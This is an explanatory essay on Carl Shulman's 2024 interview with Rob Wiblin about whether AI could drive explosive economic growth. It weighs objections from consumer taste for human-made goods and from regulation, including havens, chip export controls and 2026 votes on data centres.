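# Could consumer taste or regulation stop explosive growth? Carl Shulman's 2024 exchange with Rob Wiblin

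## The interview and the growth scenario in dispute

World output now doubles about every 15 years. Some researchers think artificial intelligence could shorten that to a few years, or even a few months. "Explosive growth" usually means growth above 30 per cent a year, a threshold taken from the researcher Tom Davidson. At 30 per cent, output would double in a little over two and a half years. Most arguments for explosive growth concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every job a human can learn, including managing firms and controlling robots. Critics reply that some bottleneck would remain even with AGI, or that people would not allow such growth.

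Carl Shulman defended one of the fastest versions of the explosive growth scenario in a two-part interview with Rob Wiblin, released in June and July 2024 on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Shulman is an independent researcher who studied philosophy and then law, and he had been thinking about the subject for about 20 years. Wiblin, the host, trained in economics. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* covers the growth argument and most of the objections to it. The second part covers government and politics, including whether anyone should pause AI research.

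### How an economy would copy itself

Shulman's argument starts from labour's role in ordinary growth. A firm can build a second factory, but without a second workforce the new building adds little. In a textbook production function where capital accounts for a third of output and labour for two-thirds, doubling the machines while the number of workers stays fixed raises output by about 26 per cent. Each further doubling costs twice as much as the last and raises output by the same 26 per cent, so at some point the return becomes too low for anyone to save. Doubling the workers along with the machines would double output, but the human population grows by about 1 per cent a year and biologically could grow by at most about 4 per cent.

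AGI would remove this limit, because computers and robots would do the work, and investment can produce more of both. The speed of growth would then depend on how long the whole stock of mines, power plants, chip factories and robots takes to produce another stock like itself. Invention would also speed up, since the same computers could do the work of billions of researchers, and better technology would shorten the time needed to double the stock. When Wiblin suggested that extra intelligence might bring steeply declining returns, Shulman answered that most of the argument still holds if AI merely matches the best humans and there is a great deal of it.

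Living things show that physics allows very short copying times. Cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days, and fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in weeks. Wiblin pointed out that bigger and more complicated organisms double more slowly, and an industrial economy is more complicated than a fly. Shulman accepted the trend but attributed much of it to the difficulty of finding food. Chickens with unlimited feed reach an enormous size in six weeks, which no wild bird could do. Humans also spend years learning, whereas a trained AI model can be copied onto another computer.

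Biology only shows what is possible, so Shulman also worked from present-day prices. Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $30,000 and had, on Shulman's estimate, computing power close to that of a human brain, though less memory. A skilled worker on $100 an hour earns $30,000 in 300 hours, so a chip that did the same job could earn the price of another chip in under two weeks of continuous running. Shulman qualified this by noting that chipmakers spread the cost of their plant over many years. A company such as TSMC, with about $100 billion of plant and equipment and yearly revenue of about $70 billion, would have to charge far more to recover that money in one year. Even at a much higher price, a chip would earn back its cost quickly. A more serious problem is that the calculation holds only while an hour of AI labour sells for $100, and Shulman expects the price of a lawyer's or doctor's time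 to collapse once machines supply it. The chip figure is therefore best read as a measure of how strong the incentive to invest would be at the beginning, and it is little guide to the doubling time later on.

Energy is a better test because it does not depend on wages. In studies, the leading solar cells return the energy used to make them in under a year, and the best cases, thin-film cells in equatorial deserts, do so in about two-thirds of a year. Rapid expansion lengthens the payback time, since the energy for building the panel factories is needed at the start. But the price of solar power has fallen from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1, and Shulman thought another tenfold improvement or so in the technology was plausible. That would allow energy supply to double in about a month. This figure is an extrapolation, whereas the two-thirds of a year is based on measurement.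 Anyone who thinks solar manufacturing is near its limits can reject the extrapolation, but they would still have to explain why the economy would not double every year or two.

The process ends when energy, materials or the Earth's capacity to shed heat runs out. Humanity uses roughly 10 trillion watts, while sunlight delivers about 200,000 trillion to the top of the atmosphere. Harvesting 5 or 10 per cent of that sunlight would give each living person about a million watts. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, this would support 50,000 brain-equivalents per person. If each worked all 8,760 hours of the year, at $100 an hour, they would provide about $44 billion of skilled labour per person per year, which Shulman rounded up to more than $50 billion. Nobody would pay today's prices in such a world, but the figure indicates the scale.

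From present energy use to that ceiling is a factor of about a thousand, or ten doublings. With one doubling a month, the whole expansion on Earth takes ten months. At 30 per cent a year it takes about 26 years. Both count as explosive growth, and yet in the first case a government elected at the start would still be in office at the end. (Space offers far more room: Shulman put the energy and cooling capacity of the rest of the solar system at about 2 billion times the Earth's.)

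Wiblin asked how likely it was that the world would go through something like this, or clearly begin to, within 20 years. Shulman said "more likely than not". He was unsure how fast AI could improve itself through better software without more chips. He was more confident that, once machines could do the work, industry would grow rapidly until a lack of natural resources stopped it.

### Expectations in late 2026

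AI progress since the interview has been faster than most forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated it, although large effects on GDP and employment, which few people predicted, have not appeared. Researchers still disagree about what comes next. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50 per cent. Even Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, falls within Shulman's 20 years.

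The national accounts show little of this so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds a steep rise in data-centre investment but only small effects on productivity growth and the labour market. It attributes the recent pickup in American productivity to causes that predate generative AI. Wiblin asked in 2024 why growth was not already speeding up if the transition was near. Shulman replied that computers had so far done only a small part of the economy's tasks, so adding computing power without expanding the rest brought diminishing returns. He said a doubling of computing power had historically brought perhaps a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue, and he expected that fraction to climb towards one or beyond as AI learned to replace whole workers. Flat growth figures are therefore weak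 evidence against the scenario, and that fraction is a more useful indicator.

Economists as a group do not expect explosive growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the forecasts of academic economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, compared with 2.0 per cent in typical medium-run official and private forecasts. Economists put a 14 per cent chance on exceptionally rapid AI progress. Even if that happened, the experts forecast growth of only around 4 per cent. However, AI in this "rapid" scenario surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, while Shulman's argument is about AI that can do all of them.

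### The Baumol effect and the missing premise

Shulman thought the economists' biggest arguments were versions of the Baumol effect. When productivity rises quickly in one sector and slowly in another, the fast sector's goods become cheap and the slow sector takes a growing share of spending. Agriculture is the standard example. In 1800 people spent most of their income on food. Farming then became vastly more productive, food became cheap, and agriculture shrank to a small part of the economy, so another doubling of farm productivity would now add little to total output. Education and health care, where productivity has risen slowly, take a much larger share of spending than they did. The worry about AI is that machines could make half the economy's goods almost free, but the other half, which they cannot help produce, would limit overall growth.

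Shulman gave two answers. First, the Baumol effect operated throughout the Industrial Revolution, yet the world economy is now hundreds of times larger. Second, he considered a sector that AI cannot affect and that starts with 1 per cent of spending. If its share rose to 99 per cent while the output of everything else rose a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold, he said, people's total consumption must have risen a hundredfold or more along the way.

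That is roughly right at the upper figure. The calculation assumes that the untouched sector's output stays flat and that the elasticity of substitution is constant, meaning that people's readiness to swap one kind of good for the other does not change. If each sector's growth is weighted by its share of that year's spending, as in official statistics, total output rises about 32-fold in the thousandfold case and a hundredfold in the ten-thousandfold case. The result depends heavily on how much of today's spending goes to things machines would not produce. If the untouched sector starts at half of spending, as in Wiblin's illustration, a thousandfold rise in everything else raises total output less than threefold by the time the sector's share reaches 99 per cent.

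Shulman argued that many of the proposed bottlenecks fail because they amount to denying that AGI exists. An economist might say that brilliant automated research would still need marketing, management or entrepreneurs, but humans learn to do all these jobs, so AGI can do them by definition. Shulman said he had heard this objection several times from capable economists who turned out to be picturing something closer to current software. Some changed their views considerably once they noticed this. Others told him that the hypothetical was too far from existing technology to be worth discussing. A related response is to accept that AI could do the thinking but assume that nobody will ever build a dexterous robot.

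This evidence comes from accounts of conversations, so it cannot show how many economists make the mistake. The 2026 survey gives some reason to doubt that the mistake explains the whole gap, since the experts' disagreement came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Shulman also recommended a review by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who tried to quantify the usual objections and found it hard to choose values that ruled out explosive growth. Erdil is now on the cautious side about timing, so the debate does not divide neatly into believers and sceptics.

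### Who raised which objection

If one accepts the premise in full, the remaining limits on growth come from what people want or permit. Both speakers raised such limits. Wiblin introduced his first batch of objections as things that gave him pause, and one of the two that matter most here was construction. At Shulman's doubling times, Wiblin said, the world might end up building thousands of nuclear power plants every couple of months, when it now struggles to finish a dozen a year and often refuses to build them at all. Shulman then brought up the legal limits on housing in cities such as San Francisco, but argued that places with looser rules would attract the investment.

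The other was the demand for safety. Wiblin suggested that after a few doublings, people would be far richer, have more to lose, and find the world changing every couple of months. They might well give up some income for a slower pace, and better technology for monitoring one another might help states agree on it. Shulman accepted much of this and thought a significant slowdown was possible if the great powers could settle their fears of one another's military advantage.

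Neither man held the human-preference objection, that people will insist on goods and services from other people. Shulman introduced it when Wiblin asked what else economists say, and compared the preference to the taste for organic food or for the original *Mona Lisa*. Wiblin had heard the idea before and asked him to spell it out. He then joined in arguing against it, saying he had no children yet but was already desperate to hire a robot nanny.

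## Would people insist on human-made goods and services?

Computers play far better chess than any human, yet people still pay to watch human champions because they want to see what a person can do. The human-preference objection extends this to much of the economy. A patient may want to hear bad news from someone who is also mortal, and a believer may want a priest to hear confession. If buyers want something because it comes from a human, no machine can supply it, however capable. The result would be a Baumol effect caused by taste rather than a technical limit. Growth would slow even if everything else became almost free, because human hours would limit the part of consumption people cared about.

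Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, gives perhaps the fullest recent version of this argument in *What will be scarce?* (2026). Imas expects spending to move towards a "relational sector" in which the human is part of the product. American households in the top fifth by income spend about 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, and the gap is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Demand for what this sector offers is hard to satisfy when people buy it for status, because status depends on having what others lack. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21 per cent more, apparently because they assumed that an AI could always make another. Imas claims that human work will remain a substantial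 part of rich economies, not that labour's share of total income will rise.

### The robot nanny and the billionaire waiter

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman responded to the claim that nobody will ever want a robot nanny, which he thought might have come from Tim Berners-Lee. He said parents want a nanny who is always available and gives the child individual attention. Once the technology matured, a robot could be wittier than the best human nanny and use data from millions of other children to understand the child better. It would never hurt the child or get lazy once the parents had left, and it could provide excellent medical care in an emergency. Parents could adjust how strongly the child bonded with it. Round-the-clock human care requires a team, whose members have to tell each other what they know about the child and cannot forget what they learn about the family.

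Shulman also mentioned education, since individual tutoring is one of the best-measured ways to improve school performance. A listener pointed out in a written reply that better schooling matters less to parents once human skills earn little. That removes part of the robot's advantage, though some parents value learning for its own sake, and the robot's safety and availability matter whatever the child later earns.

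The nanny example is a good answer to people who underestimate the machine, but it has little force against someone who grants the machine every advantage and still wants a human, a case Shulman set aside as "pure taste-based discrimination". His argument about cost still applies to that person. If incomes are roughly equal, paying for an hour of someone else's service takes about an hour of one's own work. A parent who wanted human care all day and night would have to work similar hours, perhaps minding somebody else's child. Most people would not do that to get worse care than a robot offers for almost nothing. Wiblin added that people would have little reason to take the nanny job, since everyone would be rich and have far better ways to spend their free time.

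Shulman's comic example was Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk taking turns as waiters at each other's dinners because they love having a billionaire waiter. They could afford it, but no billionaire spends a fortune this way. As an extreme case, he imagined a society whose members care only about time with the original *Mona Lisa*. They would not give up an hour with it for a planet-sized palace with its own film and drug industries. Machines could not provide anything these people want, but real consumers want many other things.

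The cost argument weakens when wealth is unequal. Waiters today mostly serve people who earn more than they do, and if a few people owned most of the machines, each could easily afford hundreds of servants. Shulman expected democracies to prevent this through redistribution. In one of his illustrations, a typical person could earn $500,000 a year in wages but receive $100 million from land and natural resources. Few people with that income would wait tables for the money. He was less hopeful about dictatorships and oligarchies.

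The argument also weakens when one person serves many. A two-hour concert for 10,000 people uses less than a second of the singer's time per listener, so nobody has to work an hour to pay for an hour of music. But this helps the objection less than it seems to, because if millions can watch the same footballer on a screen, human hours hardly limit how much football people consume, though stadium seats and private lessons stay scarce.

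Some people would also do the work for pleasure. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had participants design simple computer games with an AI coding agent, and 92 per cent were willing to pay something to do the task rather than skip it. That figure overstates the pleasure, because skipping also meant losing a bonus, but 87.5 per cent said they had at least moderately enjoyed the work. Coaching a team or leading a choir might attract people in the same way, though night shifts looking after a stranger's baby probably would not.

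So the cost argument cannot show that human services would disappear, but it does show how strong the taste for them must be for them to survive. People will stop buying a human service if they value an hour of it less than an hour of their own time, and a service that nobody buys cannot hold back growth. If they value it more, they will keep trading their own hours for other people's, and the number of hours is limited.

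### How much growth a taste could prevent

A standard utility function shows what the strength of the taste does to growth. Let h be consumption of human-made goods and m consumption of machine-made goods, with both starting at 1:

U = [a·h^ρ + (1−a)·m^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is the initial share of spending on human-made goods, and ρ sets the elasticity of substitution. When ρ = −1, the formula simplifies to U = 1/(a/h + (1−a)/m) and the elasticity is 0.5, so if human-made goods become 10 per cent more expensive relative to machine-made ones, people reduce the relative quantity they buy by only about 5 per cent.

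Suppose machine output rises 1,000-fold and human output stays fixed. If a is 0.01, U rises about 91-fold, to 1/(0.01 + 0.00099), and human-made goods account for 91 per cent of spending. If a is 0.5, U only doubles.

People can also change jobs. If the workforce starts out divided in the same proportions as spending, moving everyone into human-made work multiplies h by 1/a. With unlimited machine goods, U then rises by a factor of 1/a².

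| Human-made share of spending at the start | Rise in U if machine output grows 1,000-fold | Human-made share afterwards | Rise in U if all labour moves and machine goods are unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91-fold | 91% | 10,000-fold |
| 10% | 9.9-fold | 99.1% | 100-fold |
| 30% | 3.3-fold | 99.8% | 11-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 99.9% | 4-fold |

Even the threefold rise would count as explosive growth if it came within four years or so, but it would soon be over.

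Official statistics would show the slowdown because they weight sectors by spending. In this model, measured growth is the same as growth in U. In the 1 per cent case, the first doubling of machine output raises GDP by 98 per cent. The doubling from 500 to 1,000 raises it by only 9 per cent, although it adds 500 times as much physical output. GDP growth could therefore return to ordinary rates while factories kept multiplying.

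The review of growth objections that Shulman recommended to Wiblin uses a version of this function with many goods. It assumes that a fraction f of tasks has value only when humans do them, that machines supply everything else without limit, and that all workers move into the human-only tasks. GDP then rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). The review treats an f of 5 to 10 per cent and an elasticity of 0.7 as realistic, in which case GDP rises roughly 2,000-fold to 20,000-fold. In its pessimistic case, with f at 25 per cent and an elasticity of one-third, GDP rises eightfold. The review concludes that human preferences are "very unlikely" to block explosive growth.

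The pessimistic case is less reassuring than that verdict. At 30 per cent a year, an eightfold rise in GDP takes about eight years, and then this source of growth is used up. The eightfold rise also requires everyone to move into human-only work. If the number of people doing such work stays the same, GDP only doubles, and if people choose leisure, as Wiblin expected, it could rise by less. With the number of human-only workers unchanged, the review's preferred values still give a rise of about 200-fold to 1,100-fold. But those values are judgements about consumers, and the result depends heavily on whether f is nearer 5 per cent or 30 per cent.

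In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, gives a low figure of 1.1 per cent of American GDP, which covers all arts, entertainment and recreation. Imas also counts education, care, hospitality and various local services, which employ nearly 50 million Americans, around three in ten workers. But much of what those workers do doesn't gain value from being done by a human. In a 2026 debate with Trammell, hosted by Patel, Imas gave the example of a doctor who spends much of the day on insurance forms and phone calls. A machine could do all of that and leave the human to deliver the diagnosis and offer support. Counting tasks instead of whole jobs lowers the share, but Imas said that nobody has the data to say by how much.

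### What people pay for human work

The best experimental test so far goes against the objection. Conlon and Schwardmann created a small market with 1,025 American participants and more than 1,600 computer games. People designed some of the games by directing an AI coding agent. An AI model designed the others, and the same agent carried out its designs. Buyers stated how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a redesigned game for at least a minute instead of the basic version, under rules that gave them a reason to answer truthfully. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the humans'. The AI had only one attempt at each game and could not test it, while the human designers had three rounds of changes. Professional game developers, graphic designers and other creative workers did better than amateurs but still worse than the AI.

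The experimenters told some buyers who had designed each game and left others to guess. Across the studies, the AI-designed games earned 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones when buyers did not know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The difference between those two leads is well within chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. This is evidence against a general taste for human work, though the humans contributed little, since an AI had written the code for every game. The buyers also never met the designers, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that buyers might prefer human-designed games if they and the designers knew each other.

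Music gives a different result. In *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) describe a 2024 experiment with pop and electronic dance songs. Listeners liked the AI-generated songs better, but once they knew AI had made them, they were less willing to pay for them or hear them again. Pop listeners accounted for most of the effect. In another of their 2024 experiments, using only electronic dance music, the AI label did not lower listeners' ratings. Perhaps the singer matters more to pop fans than to dance fans, who mostly want the sound.

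People who say they would pay more for human-made work may not do so. In the survey *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story labelled as either human-written or AI-generated and asked how much money or effort they would give to finish it. Readers rated the story lower when it carried the AI label, but they offered as much to read the rest and spent as long on it, so the survey figure is a poor guide to spending.

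None of these experiments covers nursing, worship or childcare, where the objection is most plausible. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) offers one hint. It asked people what they would pay for AI help in different parts of life, and the median was $8.99 a month for help at work and $2 for mental health and emotional support. People may want a human for comfort, but they may also doubt that today's AI is good at it, or feel no need for such a service. An experiment would have to offer equally good human and machine care at different prices to separate these explanations.

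### Would the taste grow as people became richer?

Even a mild taste for human-made goods could come to dominate spending if people eventually have enough of everything else. Trammell illustrates this with the function u = 10(1−e^−K) + (1−e^−L), where K is machine-made and L human-made consumption. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most 1. Starting from one unit of each, human-made goods take about 9 per cent of spending. If machine output grows tenfold and human output stays fixed, they take about 99 per cent, because an extra machine-made good is then worth almost nothing. Measured consumption rises only about fourfold as this happens.

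Shulman's argument about a sector that grows from 1 to 99 per cent of spending fails if people stop wanting more machine-made goods.

Trammell does not expect demand for machine-made goods to run out, mainly because people invent new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have reasoned that people would eventually own enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their extra income on singers. A thousand years later, people still spend almost none of their income on singers, because cars and smartphones offer things that no number of horses could. AI would speed up such invention. Watching a human performer also takes time that people could spend on something else. Many people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver, and rich passengers with that preference would refuse the human driver even if the ride were free.

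Some of Trammell's other arguments are less useful here, because he was asking whether labour's share of income would stay high. He suggests that people might spend their money on natural beaches, historical artefacts and clear flight paths instead of human services. That spending would reduce labour's share, but machines cannot make more of these things either, so it would limit growth just as spending on human services would.

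Imas answers that the decline of craftsmen shows only what people buy when they are short of money. Households chose machine-made shirts because they were cheap, and may go back to tailors once shirts cost next to nothing. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell replied that the rich seem to have spent more than the poor on human-made things ever since the Dark Ages. Societies have become hundreds of times richer since then, yet the share of spending that goes to human performers is still close to zero. This is strong evidence against Imas's view in the case of performers, but weaker evidence in the case of teaching or nursing, where spending has stayed high because only humans could do the work. Past spending on those services doesn't show how much would continue if machines could do the work equally well.

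### Output that does not depend on taste

A diner who insists on a human waiter is unlikely to care whether a human mined the copper in the restaurant's wiring. Trammell's growth model captures this by giving consumption and capital separate equations, with human labour only in the consumption equation. In the capital equation, robots build more robots. If each robot can build A robots a year, a fraction s of them do so, and a fraction δ wear out each year, the stock grows at a rate sA − δ. A taste for human service could hold consumption almost flat while the stock of machines doubled every few months. Patel similarly described the machine economy as a closed loop in which there is no demand for human baristas.

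Shulman was mainly interested in the "core industrial loop" of energy, mining, computers and military hardware, and he told 80,000 Hours that whether robots can look human is irrelevant to it. According to the review he recommended, energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively even if preferences held back GDP.

People will keep building machines only if somebody wants them. Owners who save to consume later have less reason to build another factory if they will barely value its products. But Trammell points to buyers whose demand may never run out, including people who want longer lives and philanthropists who want to create happy artificial minds. Others compete over who owns the most, and two such people could in principle be enough to keep capital accumulating. Governments also compare their arms with their rivals', so their demand can keep rising after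 consumers have had enough.

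## Could national or local regulation hold growth back?

Even if people wanted everything machines could make, governments might forbid building the machines. In the 80,000 Hours interview, this was partly why Wiblin doubted that thousands of nuclear plants could be built every couple of months. He said many people would understandably find a hundredfold or thousandfold rise in construction hard to believe, even with robots to do the work.

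Shulman first argued that such a rise is possible. He said one of that size has already happened, since about 10 million early humans once lived with little more than stone axes, and 8 billion people now produce vastly more. The number of builders also grows with the number of buildings. If one power plant serves 10,000 people, it is not strange for every additional 10,000 workers, human or robot, to build another.

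Shulman accepted that legal limits on building have raised house prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction. But Dubai and cities in China have gone up very quickly because the authorities allowed it. A regulatory haven is a jurisdiction that attracts an activity by permitting what others forbid. Shulman's example was the United Arab Emirates, which has tried to build a non-oil economy by offering business a favourable environment. He expected the Emirates to allow construction if it could multiply their income a hundredfold, even if the United States forbade it and gave up incomes of $1 million or $10 million per person. People elsewhere would see the result and press their governments to relax the rules. Cheap AI lawyers would also make it easier to handle the paperwork, though opponents of a project could hire the same lawyers.

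Suppose one haven starts with 0.5 per cent of world output, roughly the Emirates' share, and the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent a year. If the haven's output doubles every month, it adds more than 30 per cent to world output within six months. If it doubles every year, world growth passes 30 per cent a year only after six or seven years. Strict rules everywhere else would therefore gain very little time in Shulman's fastest case, but a useful amount in a slower one.

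A small haven would also run short of space. Covering the Emirates' roughly 84,000 square kilometres with 20 per cent efficient solar panels would produce about 4 trillion watts on average, less than half of what humanity uses now. That is a huge amount for some 11 million residents, but the ceiling in Shulman's scenario is thousands of times higher. Shulman expected growth to spread from the haven to its trading partners, then to the oceans and space. Trading partners would have to agree to this, but most of the ocean lies outside any state's territory.

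Permissive rules may not be enough to attract investment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that technology and institutions do more to make countries rich than the accumulation of machines and workers does. As evidence, it notes that migrants from poor countries close more than 40 per cent of the wage gap with Americans as soon as they arrive. If that is right, a haven also needs courts and property rights that investors trust. The Emirates have a long record of hosting foreign companies, but many places with weak building laws do not.

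### Nuclear power, modified crops and nuclear weapons

People who expect regulation to stop AI-driven growth often point to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Shulman agreed that governments had treated nuclear power badly. It kills far fewer people than coal or gas, yet safety rules have made it too expensive in most countries, and Germany and Japan turned against it even after building reactors.

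But Shulman thought the gains from nuclear power were too small to make it a good comparison for explosive growth. France gets much of its electricity from reactors at low cost, and countries that copied it would have had slightly cheaper power and cleaner air. France also could not supply the rest of the world by making energy at a tenth of the price of fossil fuels and exporting it as hydrogen or liquid fuel. Similarly, he said, one country that permits genetically modified crops cannot deliver most of their possible benefit. An automated economy, by contrast, could keep expanding from wherever it started. No country lost the Cold War because it had too few civilian reactors, but a state that stayed out of explosive growth might find itself militarily helpless.

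For that reason Shulman found nuclear weapons a closer comparison. Nothing else offered the same power, and he said that the great powers, and states without a nuclear-armed protector, all pursued them. This overstates the history, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and many countries outside any nuclear alliance never built them, partly because other states controlled the supply of the necessary materials. The comparison still holds, because explosive growth requires only a few states to go ahead, but the history suggests that control over a scarce input can keep the number of such states small.

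Shulman was willing to debate whether the chance of a large regulatory slowdown was 10 per cent or 90 per cent. But he did not accept that planning disputes in a few rich, progressive cities show that states would forgo something like a second Industrial Revolution.

### Laws that keep humans in charge

Governments could allow AI but require humans to make the important decisions, and firms might choose to do the same. Wiblin described companies that let AI do every job except the chief executive's, so the whole business moves only as fast as one person can work out what it should do.

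Shulman replied that management is one of the most valuable places to use AI, because managers' wages are high and their decisions affect everything else. Firms that handed control to AI would earn more, he said, and some that refused would go bankrupt. If a law required a human decision, a human would rubber-stamp whatever the AI advised, much as chief executives and politicians already sign documents that their subordinates wrote. If a rule did reduce productivity, businesses would press for its repeal. Wiblin agreed that cautious companies would follow once bolder ones had shown that handing control to AI worked.

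The rubber-stamp argument works well against a law that requires only a signature. But a legislature could also make the signatory personally liable for mistakes, or require a doctor to examine every patient. Domestic competition would not remove such a law by itself, because the law would bind every firm in the country equally. The pressure would have to come from lobbying or from rivals abroad, so this part of Shulman's case depends on havens existing.

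Even strict rules of this kind might leave room for a lot of growth, because they limit output in the same way as a taste for human-made goods. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), the review that Shulman recommended, argues that output can still rise a hundredfold when humans must do 10 per cent of all tasks.

Where the reserved tasks are in the economy matters more. A rule that only humans may act as judges would barely affect mining or chip production, but a rule that a human inspector must approve every new power plant and factory would affect them directly. After ten doublings there would be about a thousand times as many plants to inspect, and the number of inspectors could not keep up. Either they would stop inspecting properly or construction would slow down.

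### Limits on computing power

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation looks more plausible than it did a decade earlier, because AI now depends on vast amounts of data and computing power, and training an advanced model requires large installations that a government can find. They suggest that governments could, for some time, enforce limits on training runs of about 10^27 operations or more. Governments could also ban AI from particular kinds of work, or interpret copyright law so strictly that companies could not train on most existing text. A large and visible failure of an AI system might frighten people into supporting such measures.

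Falling costs would gradually undo the limits on training. According to estimates in the review, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months, and the price of computing halves about every two and a half years. If both trends continued for a decade, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost between $6,000 and $350,000. The estimates are uncertain, but the human brain shows how far costs could fall, since it needs very little energy and data. Enforcing the limits could eventually require surveillance of almost everyone who owns a computer.

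This argument is stronger against a ban on creating AGI than against a limit on growth, because someone might one day train a powerful model in secret, but nobody can hide a doubling of the world's power plants and factories. A government that wanted only to prevent explosive growth could allow AGI and deny permits for new plants and factories.

Erdil and Besiroglu point to the historical example of Britain, which tried to keep the technologies of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. People still smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament repealed the bans once they were plainly futile. The episode is good evidence that valuable technology is hard to contain, but weaker evidence about domestic regulation, because Britain never tried to stop its own factories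 from using the machines.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect and has not stopped proliferation, more than the regulation of nuclear energy. Shulman's view is very similar but not independent, since he gave feedback on their review. Erdil and Besiroglu count regulation as blocking explosive growth only if it keeps growth near its historical rate for several decades. A delay of five or ten years would not count, although it could matter enormously to a government that needed time to prepare.

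### Who would supply a haven with chips?

Elsewhere in the interview, Shulman mentioned a fact that weakens the haven argument. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print extremely fine patterns on silicon, and the Dutch lead the world in making them. Dutch participation is therefore very important to American controls on chip exports. Shulman argued that Dutch politicians should use this position to secure a share of the benefits of AI. But the same position would also let a few governments deny a haven advanced chips and the equipment to make them, even if it had repealed its building laws.

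These governments have less reason to worry than the British precedent suggests. A mechanic could memorize the design of a spinning machine, but a lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs regular servicing by its maker. Shulman also suggested tracking the location of AI chips so that governments could regulate them later if necessary, but he warned that a tracking system would take years to set up.

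Chip controls would work best before a haven had begun to grow, because one that already had a large stock of chips could use its AI workers to design a rival supply chain. Both the United States and China are subsidising domestic chip industries, which would give a haven more potential suppliers. The governments that control the supply might also want explosive growth for themselves, and then only an agreement between them would prevent it.

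The Gulf states already depend on American export licences for advanced AI chips. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that will need chips under these licences. Its planned capacity is 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of tens of thousands of Nvidia's advanced chips to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. The Gulf states, Shulman's own example of a haven, can offer land, energy and loose rules, but for now they cannot expand their computing power much faster than the US government allows.

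### American votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, US voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* that they favoured limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra reviews of new developments. The successful measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses, but nine of the 40 results were only advisory. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites a poll in which 71 per cent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres.

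Opposition had stopped or delayed many projects before the vote. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) identified 46 AI data centres that local opposition had blocked or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026, together worth between $137 billion and $172 billion. Six were cancelled in 2024 and 25 in 2025. A broader count by the research firm Data Center Watch, which Fortune (2026) reported in June, found at least 75 delayed or cancelled projects worth more than $130 billion. It also found as much opposition in the first three months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

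State governments are tightening their rules too. Legislators in 41 states introduced more than 300 bills on data centres in 2026, almost twice as many as the year before, according to the think tank CBPP. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but it was vetoed, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. South Dakota allowed local governments to ban data centres. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could act (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

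It is harder to tell whether the refused projects moved elsewhere. *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) describes the clearest case. In May 2026 the planning commission of Boulder City, Nevada, voted 6 to 1 against a data centre on city land. In June the federal Bureau of Land Management approved one on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. We cannot infer from one case how often this happens, and counts of cancelled projects do not include what the developers did next. National investment in data centres has still risen steeply, so local refusals have not stopped the national expansion.

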